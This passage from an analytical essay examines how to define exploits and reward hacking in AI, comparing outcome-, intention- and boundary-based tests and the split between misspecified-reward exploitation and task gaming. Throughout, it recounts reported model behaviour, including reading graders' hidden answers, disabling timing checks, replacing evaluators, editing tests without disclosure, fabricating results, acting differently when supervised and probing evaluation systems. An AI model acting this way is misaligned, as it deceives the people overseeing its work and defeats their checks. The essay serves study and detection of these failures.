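The version based on what the designer would accept avoids this problem, because a person can judge a solution they had never thought of. But it works only if the designer knows all the facts. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people trained a simulated robot claw by choosing which of two video clips looked more like success. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. People approved of clips that they would have rejected from another angle. Krenn's result, by contrast, looked impossible at first, but he welcomed it once he understood it.

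The argument for this version can be set out in steps:

1. People set tasks for a purpose, and the score and instructions capture only part of it.
2. Whoever sets a task has the authority to decide what counts as doing it.
3. Their informed view matters more than their first reaction, because they may have overlooked a solution or been fooled by it.
4. There is a fact about what their informed view would be, even if nobody asks them.
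5. So a high-scoring solution is an exploit exactly when the person who set the task would, knowing all the facts, reject it as a way of doing the task.

It is doubtful that there is always a fact about the informed view. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, studied a benchmark in which a model handles customer service for an airline under a written policy. Passengers with basic economy tickets may not change their flights, but they may upgrade to a better cabin, and passengers in better cabins may change their flights. The policy does not settle whether someone may upgrade and then change. Two tasks depended on this question, and the benchmark accepted only one answer to each. Three models attempted each task four times, succeeding in one of 12 attempts at one task and six of 12 at the other. When the maintainers revised the benchmark, they allowed the workaround in one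 task and refused it in the other. They changed the instructions for each simulated customer but not the policy.

A supporter of the test can say that the maintainers were not fully informed, and that they would have noticed the clash and settled on one rule if someone had shown them the two tasks side by side. That is plausible, but they could reasonably have chosen either rule. An airline that wants to protect the price difference between its tickets would forbid the workaround, and one that wants to sell upgrades would allow it. Either choice would be a new decision, because the maintainers had no earlier intention on the question.

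Sports often work like this. In 1975 a Formula One team introduced a six-wheeled car, which was possible because the rules didn't mention the number of wheels. The sport banned such cars in 1983. The first hockey players to curve their sticks also did something the rules didn't cover, but hockey went on allowing curved sticks. Schneier calls both hacks and adds that hacks "aren't necessarily bad". His "hack" is therefore a wider term than "exploit", which implies that the solution is illegitimate. It would be odd to say the six-wheeled car was illegitimate all along because of what the rule-makers would have thought of it.

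This objection limits the test without refuting it. OpenAI had a settled view about what a racing boat should do, and most people who set tasks have settled views about most of the solutions they get. But the test gives no answer in many contested cases, including those where a developer and a user want different things.

The verdict may also depend on how someone describes the solution. If a passenger upgrades a cheap ticket and then changes flights, someone could accurately say that the passenger bought and used a more flexible ticket, or that they got round the ban on changing cheap tickets. A manager might approve of one description and not the other.

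Giving the manager all the facts removes some of this effect, because they would hear both descriptions. It helps less when the task itself is unclear. Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. The researchers left out capacitors, which such a circuit usually needs, to see whether evolution would exploit physical properties that engineers ignore. One high-scoring circuit turned out to be a radio receiver picking up signals from nearby computers. It failed as an oscillator but was a striking success as an answer to the researchers' question about evolution. Even if they knew everything about the circuit, they would still need to decide which task to judge it on.

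Some solutions change the person whose acceptance counts. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that makes its users easier to satisfy by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Flattery might do something similar. After months of praise from a model, a user may learn exactly how its training produced the praise and still want more. We could judge the flattery by what the user wanted before it began, but the same rule would require Krenn to judge the ten-dimensional state by what he believed before he understood it. Accepting his change of mind but not the user's requires distinguishing learning from manipulation, which already involves deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate.

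### Why the test may be circular

Suppose Terminal-Bench's makers say they reject the copied labels because copying is cheating. If an exploit is defined as whatever they would reject, the definition is then circular. Socrates raises a similar puzzle in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. If designers accept solutions because they judge them legitimate, their acceptance can't be what makes those solutions legitimate.

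Designers often have other reasons, though. OpenAI could reject the circling because the boat never finished the race, and Terminal-Bench's makers could reject the copied labels because they wanted to test whether the agent could sort records. Neither reason relies on the idea of cheating, so neither is circular. But in each case the solution failed to serve a goal, and anyone who knew that goal could apply the outcome test without asking the designer. Intention is still useful for identifying whose goal should serve as the true reward.

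Circular reasoning is harder to avoid in the case of the edited test. The user has working code either way, so if they object on learning all the facts, it is probably because they think an agent shouldn't change tests without permission. The intention test then relies on a separate view about which actions are allowed.

One way to avoid circularity is to say that the person who sets a task makes a solution legitimate by accepting it, just as someone who invents a party game can decide what counts as winning. There is then no earlier fact about legitimacy for them to get right or wrong. On this view, Move 37 would have been an exploit if the traditionalist had commissioned AlphaGo. That has some plausibility, since someone who wanted a program to teach the classical style would have good reason to complain. It is much harder to accept that a valid proof becomes an exploit because a competition's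 sponsor rejects it out of dislike for the winner. To rule this out, the test would have to count only rejections made for good reasons, meaning reasons that bear on whether the proof was a legitimate solution, and that would make the test circular again.

The circularity does no harm if asking the designer is only a way to find out whether something is an exploit. A linguist who wants to know whether a sentence is grammatical can ask a native speaker, although the speaker's approval doesn't make it grammatical. Similarly, designers tend to know best what a task was for, so their reactions are good evidence even when they aren't conclusive.

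### When models know what people wanted

Unlike the boat-racing program, language models can often work out what a designer wanted. The best-known evidence is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It describes tests of several models, mainly OpenAI's o3, on software and AI research tasks.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which that program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step the scoring program needed to measure running time, so o3's program appeared almost infinitely fast. In another run, o3 redefined what it meant for two results to be equal, so any answer matched the right one. When METR asked it to solve programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the evaluator with a function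 that always reported success.

METR showed o3 its own plan for the graphics program and asked whether it followed the user's intention. The model answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably said its actions had matched what users wanted.

How often o3 did this varied widely between sets of tasks. An earlier version of the model hacked in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, METR's large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one task it eventually happened in every run. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. METR reviewed suspicious runs by hand and thinks it may have missed some.

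Instructions made little difference. In a test whose results Rogero reprints, METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of five prompts and recorded how often its first response included a plan to hack. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when METR asked for only methods that the designer "likely intended". It was 80% when the prompt asked o3 not to cheat and 70% when it asked o3 not to reward hack. It was also 70% when the prompt said that the code would support Alzheimer's research and asked for no shortcuts. The apparent rise from 80% to 95% is a difference of three runs and may well be chance, but o3 planned to hack in most runs under every prompt.

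METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted and did something else. That seems right for the graphics program, though the evidence is not conclusive. Asking o3 whether its plan fit the user's intention hinted that it might not, and o3 may not have considered the matter while writing the code. But its answers on other tasks suggest that it wasn't just agreeing with the hint. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who hacked in the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. On tasks like these, people and models can usually tell what the designer wanted without asking, which supports the intention test.

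Newer models are less consistent about saying that what they did was wrong. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems while staying within the scope of the task. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat at least sometimes. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said that it had been allowed. AISI thinks that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

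### Awareness and blame

Some writers include awareness in the definition of an exploit. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes exploiting a loophole as deliberately misunderstanding a request, such as giving someone a single item when they asked for "some". Doing that requires understanding what the person meant. An awareness requirement would also distinguish a programmer who hardcodes the expected outputs from one whose program has an unnoticed bug, which the looser outcome test could not do.

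The drawback is that the boat would no longer be an exploit. As METR points out, the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it couldn't have known that it was doing anything wrong. In *A Hacker's Mind*, Schneier accepts that AI systems can hack without awareness and says the difference between them and people is that "humans know when they're hacking".

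Requiring awareness would also separate runs that are otherwise alike. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its researchers had a language model look for signs of awareness in runs that two other automated judges had both labelled as reward hacking. Of these runs, it found signs in all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 88.4% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but none in 47.1% of Kimi K2.5's 34. If awareness were necessary, about 16 of Kimi's runs would not be exploits, although they used the same kinds of shortcut and spoiled the measurement just as badly. In some of those runs, the model may have been aware without writing it down. *OWE-Bench* never requires stated reasoning before counting an attempt, because models differ widely in how much reasoning they reveal. It looks for commands whose purpose is clear from the commands themselves, such as an edit to the program that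 collects the results.

That approach suggests a way to distinguish hardcoding from an accidental bug without knowing anyone's intentions, by asking why a feature is present. Hardcoded outputs are in the program because they pass the tests, and the boat circled because training had rewarded circling. A bug that the tests happen to miss isn't there because it raises the score. The question applies even when the system that produced the feature understood nothing.

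Awareness isn't sufficient either. In many attempts at the programming-contest task, the agent wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the behaviour looked like something the model had learned in training, but admitted that it wasn't clear whether this was really cheating. The agent may have been trying to exploit the task, but it gained nothing from the attempt.

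Awareness matters more for blame and for deciding what to do next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compares a model that breaks the rules of a game with a child playing Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. Children sometimes misplace a disk by accident even after hearing the rules. The researchers argue that the models they tested broke the rules on purpose. Their evidence is that the models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning and that a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. A misplaced disk breaks the rules whether or not the child understood them, but an adult would explain the rules again to a confused child and have a different conversation with one who knew them.

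## Exploits as crossing a boundary

One proposal is to define an exploit as a solution that gets its high score through something the agent had no permission to do, such as reading hidden answers or changing the program that grades it. Perhaps people can recognise exploits without knowing what the agent was thinking, just as anyone watching a game of Tower of Hanoi can see when a player breaks the rules by putting a large disk on a small one.

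Whether an act is an exploit depends on whether it was permitted, not on what type of act it is. In AISI's security tests, hacking is the task, and AISI calls it cheating only when a model acts outside the task's scope or breaks the rules. A model assigned to break into a target machine is cheating if it breaks into the machine that runs the test, even if it uses the same technique for both.

### The case for the test

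Records can often show whether an agent crossed a boundary. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants the correct answer in a hidden file and automatically flags any run in which the agent reads it, so nobody has to judge the agent's answer or interpret its reasoning. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning work, uses a log of the files an agent tried to open and a hash of the grading code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the code. If the reported result differs from the true one but there is no sign of tampering or leaked data, the benchmark labels the run inconclusive rather than compromised.

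People can also write the boundary down in advance. Under the outcome test, the Go traditionalist could watch Move 37 and then propose a true reward that made it an exploit. He would have to ban that kind of shoulder hit before the match for it to count as an exploit under a boundary test. If the organisers had agreed to such a ban, the move would have been illegal, and objecting to it would no longer seem odd. The actual rules allowed the move, so the boundary test correctly classifies it as not an exploit.

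Finally, the test doesn't require knowing a model's intent, and AISI's label doesn't necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The model may have been confused about what it was allowed to do, but its action was outside the task's scope either way.

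### How computer security defines an exploit

Security researchers have a more precise account of crossing a boundary. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien (2017) starts by describing the program a developer meant to write as a finite-state machine, which is a set of possible states and rules for how each input moves the machine from one state to another.

The real program runs on a general-purpose computer, which can be in far more states than the intended machine. Some of the computer's states represent intended ones, and others occur briefly on the way from one intended state to the next. Dullien calls all the rest weird states. If an attacker gets the computer into a weird state, the program keeps applying its usual steps to a situation they were not designed for. The attacker's inputs then work like instructions for an unplanned computer, which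 Dullien calls a weird machine. *What are Weird Machines?*, a reading list on a Dartmouth College website, traces the term to a 2009 talk.

A weird state isn't enough for an exploit. The attacker must also use it to violate a security property, which is something the specification promises will always hold. Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. Its security property is that nobody can do better than guessing. Since there are $2^{32}$ possible passwords, or about 4.3 billion, an attacker who makes $n$ guesses should obtain a particular secret with a probability of at most

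$$\frac{n}{2^{32}}.$$

Dullien considers two versions of the server and an attacker who can change a single bit of its memory. One version keeps the secrets in a plain table, and the other keeps them in a linked list, in which each entry also holds the address of the next. Changing one address makes the linked-list version treat one kind of stored data as another, which lets the attacker get someone else's secret. Dullien proved that changing a bit in the table version gives no significant advantage, because an attacker who couldn't change it could achieve the same thing by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. Both versions implement the same intended machine, but this attacker can exploit only the linked-list version.

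The disabled check from Terminal-Bench fits this model well, because the agent got the real grader to accept a proof that the intended grader would have rejected.

However, the model still depends on what someone intended. Dullien writes that it is "impossible to even define 'flaw'" without considering what a bug-free version would have been, and that developers often work from a specification that is incomplete or doesn't exist. Lean's developers provided the setting that skips the kernel check, so using it put Lean into a state they had planned for. That state was weird only in relation to the grader that Terminal-Bench's makers meant to build. Similarly, the agents that surfed on boxes in hide-and-seek exploited a flaw if the simulator was meant to reproduce real physics, but made an ordinary move if the code simply defined the physics of that world.

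A defender of this view can reply that these intentions are much easier to state than everything that counts as a good solution. The server's developer only has to say that nobody may get a secret without the password, without listing every legitimate way to use the server. This is an advantage over asking a designer to judge each surprising solution after seeing it, but only when someone has specified the boundary.

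### Counting edited tests as hacking

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) used a boundary rule to study what coding agents do when the tests are wrong. The agents worked on nine hard programming problems with known defects in their tests or checkers. One problem allowed any pair of numbers with a certain property, but its checker accepted only one particular pair, so an agent could fail with a correct solution.

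Gomez set the rule before analysing the data. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or modified the test files, even if its submitted solution was correct. GPT-4o checked the final code for signs of hardcoding, and hash comparisons showed whether the test files had changed. Reading the test files without changing them didn't count as reward hacking.

Gomez gives three reasons for judging acts instead of outcomes:

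- The rule is clear enough to fix in advance, whereas an outcome rule depends on how someone later checks whether each solution is correct.
- Policies for agents usually prohibit actions, so a measure based on actions fits them naturally.
- The researchers who built the benchmark from which the problems came had treated a similar case the same way.

The experiment tested two ways of reducing hacking, an escalation channel (a tool the agent could use to report a problem to a human reviewer) and a written policy against reward hacking. Gomez ran eight models with neither, with each alone and with both, for a total of 360 runs per condition. The last column of the table shows the hacking rate if edited tests don't count as hacking when independent checks found the solution correct.

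| Condition | Runs with hardcoding only | Runs with edited tests | Edited tests but correct solution | Hacking rate under Gomez's rule | Rate without the correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 35 | 30 | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Escalation channel | 32 | 22 | 16 | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Policy | 12 | 23 | 18 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Both | 4 | 15 | 6 | 5.3% | 3.6% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining hacking. The share of problems solved hardly changed, from 50.6% with neither measure to 52.5% with both. A short instruction not to reward hack, with no channel or policy document, reduced the hacking rate only to 16.9%. Agents filed 154 reports, and 153 of them named the actual defect. Only two reports came from runs that also involved hacking.

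This is good evidence that agents hack less on such tasks when they have a clear alternative. The channel's own contribution is less clear, because agents also read in the text introducing it that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. Hacking rates across the nine problems ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% when agents had neither measure. The 23.6% isn't typical of all models, since Gomez left out six whose initial rates were below 8%.

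The choice of definition makes little difference to the main result. Having both measures cuts hacking by 78% under Gomez's rule and by 76% if runs with correct solutions don't count as hacking. But the choice makes a big difference to some models' totals. Across the four conditions, Gemini 3.5 Flash edited the tests in 24 runs and submitted a correct solution in 23 of them. Excluding those 23 runs lowers its hacking total from 46 to 23.

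These runs are real examples of the edited-test case. In 70 of the 95 runs with edited tests, the agent's solution was correct, and many of the checkers would have rejected correct solutions. Under Gomez's rule, all 70 count as hacking, whatever the agent's reason for the edit. This strictness has some merit, because a user who relies on a test file needs to know whether it has changed, and only two of the 70 agents mentioned the edit in their submitted answers. But if the edit is objectionable because the agent didn't mention it, an agent that openly corrected a faulty test would have done nothing wrong, and its edit would still count as hacking under the rule.

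Some agents also probably had not crossed a boundary that anyone had set for them. Without the policy, the instructions allowed agents to edit files and did not exclude the test files. Gomez had written the rule in advance but hadn't told those agents about it. Applying the rule to them anyway is fine for measuring how a policy changes behaviour, since the researcher needs to count the same acts in every condition, but it is a weaker basis for calling their edits illegitimate.

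Even the agents that received the policy could have found it unclear. It defined reward hacking as getting a passing score without a correct, general solution, but it also listed modifying tests among the prohibited acts. An agent that fixed a bad test and solved the problem would have committed a prohibited act without meeting the definition of reward hacking.

### Tracking how a run gets its score

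Hashes of two test files can't reveal every way of interfering with a score. Zheng and colleagues designed BenchShield to track everything that can affect the score throughout a run. They divide the process into six stages: the benchmark sets up the task, the agent works on it, the agent hands over its files, the grader computes an outcome, the system collects the score, and the benchmark releases any logs or feedback.

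They derived seven conditions by tracing known exploits back through these stages and asking which boundary had failed.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see protected material, such as hidden answers |
| Authority | The agent can't change or control anything that belongs to the grader |
| Handoff | Only the files that the task declares can pass from the agent to the grader |
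| Reward provenance | The reported score comes from the trusted grader |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed output never counts as success |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers from earlier runs don't reveal or alter protected material |
| Semantic adequacy | An accepted result means what the benchmark intends it to mean |

The first six rows are structural, so a system can check them by tracking who controls what and where information goes. Zheng and colleagues wrote them as a formal model and used a program to verify that its safe configurations never reach a forbidden state. They also verified that an honest agent could still complete the task, since a benchmark that blocked every agent would be secure but useless. These checks apply only to the model, so someone still has to confirm that the real benchmark matches it.

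To apply the conditions to a task, BenchShield needs a task binding, a file that specifies who controls each resource and what the agent may hand over. For the telecom records, the binding lets the agent see the records and use the internet but forbids the published labels. It also requires a reviewer to determine whether the agent inferred the groups from the records or copied them. Software can fill in much of a binding from the task's files, but someone who knows the task's purpose has to decide whether a public web page is a legitimate source or gives away the answers.

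BenchShield then gives one of four verdicts, separately from the score:

- **Checked** means that the run satisfied the conditions that BenchShield checked for that task.
- **VectorExposed** means that the task left a route to an exploit open, but there is no evidence that the agent took it.
- **AgentViolation** means that the agent used a forbidden route or tried to.
- **Inconclusive** means that the evidence is missing or contradictory, or that BenchShield can't handle the case.

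The telecom task shows why it is useful to distinguish VectorExposed from AgentViolation. Every agent could reach the labels, so judging only the task would treat the honest run the same as the run in which the agent copied them. AgentViolation also covers failed attempts. In one run, an agent got a file into a protected folder through the service that managed its test environment. The grader rejected the file and the agent scored zero, but the agent had still crossed the boundary.

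To study real exploits, Zheng and colleagues drew 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones across three benchmarks. Human reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of them, or 69%. That figure doesn't estimate how often agents usually hack, because the researchers selected the runs and included exploits that people had deliberately elicited. Agents typically did some legitimate work before trying to hack, and the median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run.

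The researchers then tested whether BenchShield could distinguish an agent that used an exploit from one that only had the opportunity. The 144 test cases were known-good solutions, honest runs on vulnerable tasks and replays of known exploits. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 and was right about 121 of them, for a reported accuracy of 96%. It returned Inconclusive for the other 18, so it correctly decided 84% of all cases. It misclassified three honest runs as exploits and two exploits as unused opportunities, but it never gave an exploit the verdict Checked.

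For comparison, a language model classified runs using the task, a transcript of the agent's visible behaviour and the result, without records from the grading system. It was right 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. This supports the view that an investigator needs records from the grading system as well as the agent's transcript. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, though, because the language model worked on a smaller sample and had to answer every time. BenchShield also uses language models to interpret some of its evidence, so its 96% doesn't come from structural records alone.

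### When an agent only does what it may do

Zheng and colleagues examined six standard ways of isolating an agent from its grader, each on its own. The most effective, running the grader in a separate environment, closed the exploit routes in 82% to 95% of the vulnerable tasks for each of the first four conditions. None of the six measures affected failure handling or semantic adequacy, because both depend on how the grader interprets a result, which isolation doesn't change.

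A programmer can improve failure handling by making the grader reject anything that goes wrong. Semantic adequacy is harder to ensure, because an agent can violate it using only permitted acts. In one run, the agent had to write a program that judged whether mathematical answers were equivalent, and then report how well a language model did on a set of problems. The agent wrote only the files the task asked for, but its program looked up the expected verdicts, and it put together its results from the answer key without running the model.

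In another run, an agent had to write a program to generate movements for a simulated two-legged robot. When the checker ran the program, the program changed the robot's description so that almost any movement would pass. The record of the agent's own actions again contained no violation, because the agent had only written its solution.

BenchShield classified both runs as violations, but only because a language model compared the submissions with a statement of each task's purpose. The structural evidence alone would have left both inconclusive.

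A defender of the boundary test can reasonably reply that, in the robot case, the submitted program did change something protected, but after BenchShield had stopped monitoring the agent's actions. Better records could connect that change to the agent. The made-up results are harder for the test to handle, because the agent was supposed to hand over a results file. The benchmark's makers could add a rule that the results must come from running the model, and perhaps check the logs to enforce it. But they would know to add that rule only because they knew what the results were supposed to show.

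Rules about protected information have a similar problem. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) report that after they blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected information, it could still be reached another way. A rule that lists forbidden routes is easy to check but omits the routes nobody has found. A rule against obtaining the answer by any route covers them all, but someone has to decide whether a page the agent found contains the answer or just helpful background.

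Researchers also tend to bring intention back when they accuse an agent of something. Luo and colleagues call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They call it a violation only if evidence also shows how the agent got round the evaluation, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. They waive the knowledge requirement only for acts that are deceptive in themselves. AISI's definition, too, covers only out-of-scope or forbidden acts that serve as a shortcut, workaround or "unintended solution". These additions are sensible, since few people would call it cheating when an agent opens a forbidden file by accident and doesn't use it. But they mean that a log of forbidden acts is no longer enough to show that an agent cheated.

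The boat is a harder case for the boundary test. It is the best-known example in the field, but the test doesn't classify it as an exploit because the boat crossed no boundary. It steered with the ordinary controls and hit targets that the game awarded points for hitting. It didn't alter its score or put the game into a state the developers had failed to plan for.

A rule against circling might avoid this, but nobody had made one when the boat was trained, and another agent might find a different way to score without racing. A general rule that the boat must race properly would cover every such trick, but applying it would mean asking what OpenAI wanted. A defender would be more consistent in accepting the verdict and blaming the reward, since OpenAI rewarded points and the boat earned them within the rules. That reasonably explains who made the mistake, but the designer still has a boat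 that scores well and doesn't race, which is the problem researchers introduced the term "reward hacking" to describe.

The flattering answer also involves only permitted acts. A developer could forbid the model to praise users more than the facts warrant, but couldn't detect a violation from a file log or hash. Someone would have to read the answer and decide how much praise the user deserved.

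## The view that one word covers two phenomena

Someone who blames the boat's circling on OpenAI's reward could hardly blame the copied labels on Terminal-Bench's makers, who had told the agent not to look for solutions online. Perhaps no single test handles both cases well because they are different phenomena with the same name. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes this argument and calls the first phenomenon misspecified-reward exploitation and the second task gaming.

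### What separates the two

Misspecified-reward exploitation occurs when a model in reinforcement learning earns high reward through a strategy that its developers would have preferred not to reward, such as the boat's circling. Whether this has happened depends on the model, the reward function that trained it and the true reward, so nobody can diagnose it from behaviour alone.

Task gaming happens when a model cheats or takes a shortcut on a task stated in its instructions. In one of the essay's examples, a user asks for a haiku about nature and says it will be scored on its syllables and its number of nature words. The model replies with a poem whose first line is the word "tree" five times. Anyone can recognise this as task gaming without knowing how developers trained the model.

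| | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The reward function used in training | A measure the model knows about, such as a set of tests |
| Whose intention counts | The developer's | The user's |
| What an investigator needs to know | What training rewarded | What the instructions said and what the model did |
| Remedy | Repair the reward or the training environment | Possibly also change the model's dispositions, so that it is readier to admit defeat |

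The two phenomena can occur in the same run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to training environments during a single training run. It also mentions a set of coding tasks whose version history contained the real repair for each bug. If an agent copied the repair during training and was rewarded for doing so, it would be both gaming its task and exploiting a misspecified reward.

Misspecified-reward exploitation can occur without task gaming. For example, a model can learn to flatter more than its developers intended without cheating on anything a user asked it to do. A more trivial example in the essay is a preference model that rewards the word "genuinely" too much.

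The best example of task gaming without a flawed reward is an experiment in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout. The researchers used a prompt that encouraged a model to game coding tests, and kept only the answers that solved the problem honestly. They then trained the model on those answers without the encouraging prompt. Afterwards it gamed tests more often, even on problems of the same kind as those in training.

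The likely explanation is that the reasoning before the honest answers still concerned the tests. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The experiment shows that a model can learn task gaming from data in which every final answer is legitimate. It doesn't show that this is common, because the researchers deliberately produced the suspicious reasoning. One could also object that the labels were perfect only for the answers, and that a developer who saw the reasoning might not have wanted to reinforce it.

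### Ambiguity or a single concept

According to the essay, "reward hacking" is ambiguous in the way "bank" is. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and a dictionary can define each. If two people disagree about whether there is a bank nearby, asking which kind they mean may settle it. On the cluster view, by contrast, "exploit" expresses one concept that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions defines. Distinguishing two senses wouldn't help with cases that are contested within one of them.

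Unlike the two meanings of "bank", though, the two phenomena have something important in common, according to the essay. In both, a model scores well on a proxy but fails to do what someone truly intended. That sounds like a single definition covering two kinds of exploit, much as "vehicle" covers cars and bicycles.

But the shared description doesn't specify which proxy or whose intention counts, and investigators who choose differently can reach different verdicts on the same run. The essay gives a rule for choosing, which improves on both the outcome test and the intention test. Whether the rule settles the contested cases is still an open question.

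| Case | Misspecified-reward exploitation? | Task gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| The boat | Yes | No, nobody stated a task to it |
| Move 37 | No | No |
| The disabled check | Unknown without the agent's training history | Yes |
| The copied labels | Unknown without the agent's training history | Yes |
| The flattering answer | Yes, if training rewarded more flattery than the developer wanted | Usually not |
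| The edited test | Unknown without the agent's training history | Still contested |

This view makes the flattering answer easier to classify. The user and the developer may disagree about it, but only the developer's preference matters for misspecified-reward exploitation. The uncomfortable consequence is that if a company wanted to flatter its users into coming back, its model would not be exploiting a misspecified reward, even if the flattery served them badly.

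Separating the two phenomena does not make the case of the edited test easier to decide. The essay defines task gaming as cheating or taking shortcuts, and people who disagree about the edited test disagree about whether correcting a faulty test is cheating. The user often has no view on that, so the case is still contested within task gaming.

It can also be unclear whose intention applies to task gaming. When a company tests a model on a benchmark, nobody wants the answers for their own use. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that a benchmark's tasks and scoring must capture "the evaluator's intent". The evaluator's intent is a sensible substitute for the user's, though evaluators and customers could still disagree about the copied labels.

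### Behaviour that fits neither definition

Some behaviour looks like an exploit but belongs to neither phenomenon. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into small grid worlds. The prompts gave each model a text map, its identity in the grid and the available moves, but no objective. In one world, a short route to the goal crosses a hazardous area. The observed reward penalizes crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while a hidden score always penalizes it. GPT-5-mini took the short route whether or not a supervisor was present, averaging 28.09 by the observed reward and 13.39 by the hidden score.

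The researchers had not trained the model on this reward, so there is no evidence that it exploited a misspecified reward. They also hadn't stated a task for it to game. A supporter of the essay's distinction could call the behaviour a failure to guess an unstated rule, and another experiment partly supports this. On a looping course, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 with no stated goal and 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told the goal, so it was possible to infer. If a model can infer a task and game it, requiring the task to be written down looks arbitrary.

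It is also unclear exactly what counts as misspecified-reward exploitation. Developers sometimes train models directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Çağatan and Zhao note that such methods define a reward implicitly and lead to similar over-optimization. The essay does not treat every training process as having an implicit reward, because then any undesired behaviour would count. That is reasonable for a model that has only learned to predict internet text, but it leaves unclear whether the definition covers methods that train on preferences.

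Dharna and colleagues also divide reward hacking in two, but by where the flaw lies. In one category the reward is flawed, and in the other the environment allows something its designers thought they had ruled out. Their StarCraft II example includes both. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which could regenerate their shields. The agents learned to let the shields recover so they could damage them again. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

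Both StarCraft exploits are misspecified-reward exploitation because training rewarded them. Copying the labels is task gaming in an environment where the answers were accessible. The two divisions therefore group the cases differently.

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between their categories "necessarily fuzzy", since the reward and the environment jointly specify a task. For example, OpenAI could have stopped the boat from circling by rewarding progress round the course or by preventing the targets from reappearing, so there may be no fact about whether the reward or the environment was at fault. The essay's distinction is sharper in this respect, because whether training rewarded a behaviour is a historical question that usually has an answer, even if only the developer can find it.

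The word may also cover more than two phenomena. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, separates four mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting tests, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting aspects of quality that nobody measures. It warns against combining them into one rate. The last is hard to place in the essay's scheme. A model that writes messy code because only the tests count may have broken no instruction, yet many users would say it had taken a shortcut.

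### Does reinforcement learning cause task gaming?

If models game tasks mainly because training rewarded them for doing so, the two phenomena are often stages of one process. METR takes roughly this view. In a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, it points out that models get no reward for their scores on its evaluations, and treats their cheating there as evidence of what they learned in training. The essay's author replied that METR's results don't fully establish this. For example, training with a sound reward might have made models more persistent, which might lead them to cheat when they can't do a task.

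The largest reported difference comes from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents multi-step tasks that they can complete honestly or by a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The models have the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, but trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning straight away. In one run, R1-Zero read the script that would check its work and saw that the script never loaded the model R1-Zero was supposed to train. It submitted an empty model file with invented results.

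The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because it is large and appeared in all four families of tasks. But Thaman, who built the benchmark, calls the comparison observational because everything after the initial training differed. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit graders, or V3's training on good answers may have suppressed a tendency that both would otherwise have had. Testing the shared base model might help distinguish these explanations, though a model with so little training might be unable to do the tasks.

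Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a high exploit rate, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were trained with it and other methods, used no exploits on the standard tasks. When Thaman made the tasks harder to complete honestly but left the same shortcuts available, both models used some exploits, and the rates of the other 11 models rose too. The models hadn't changed, so task difficulty evidently matters as well as training.

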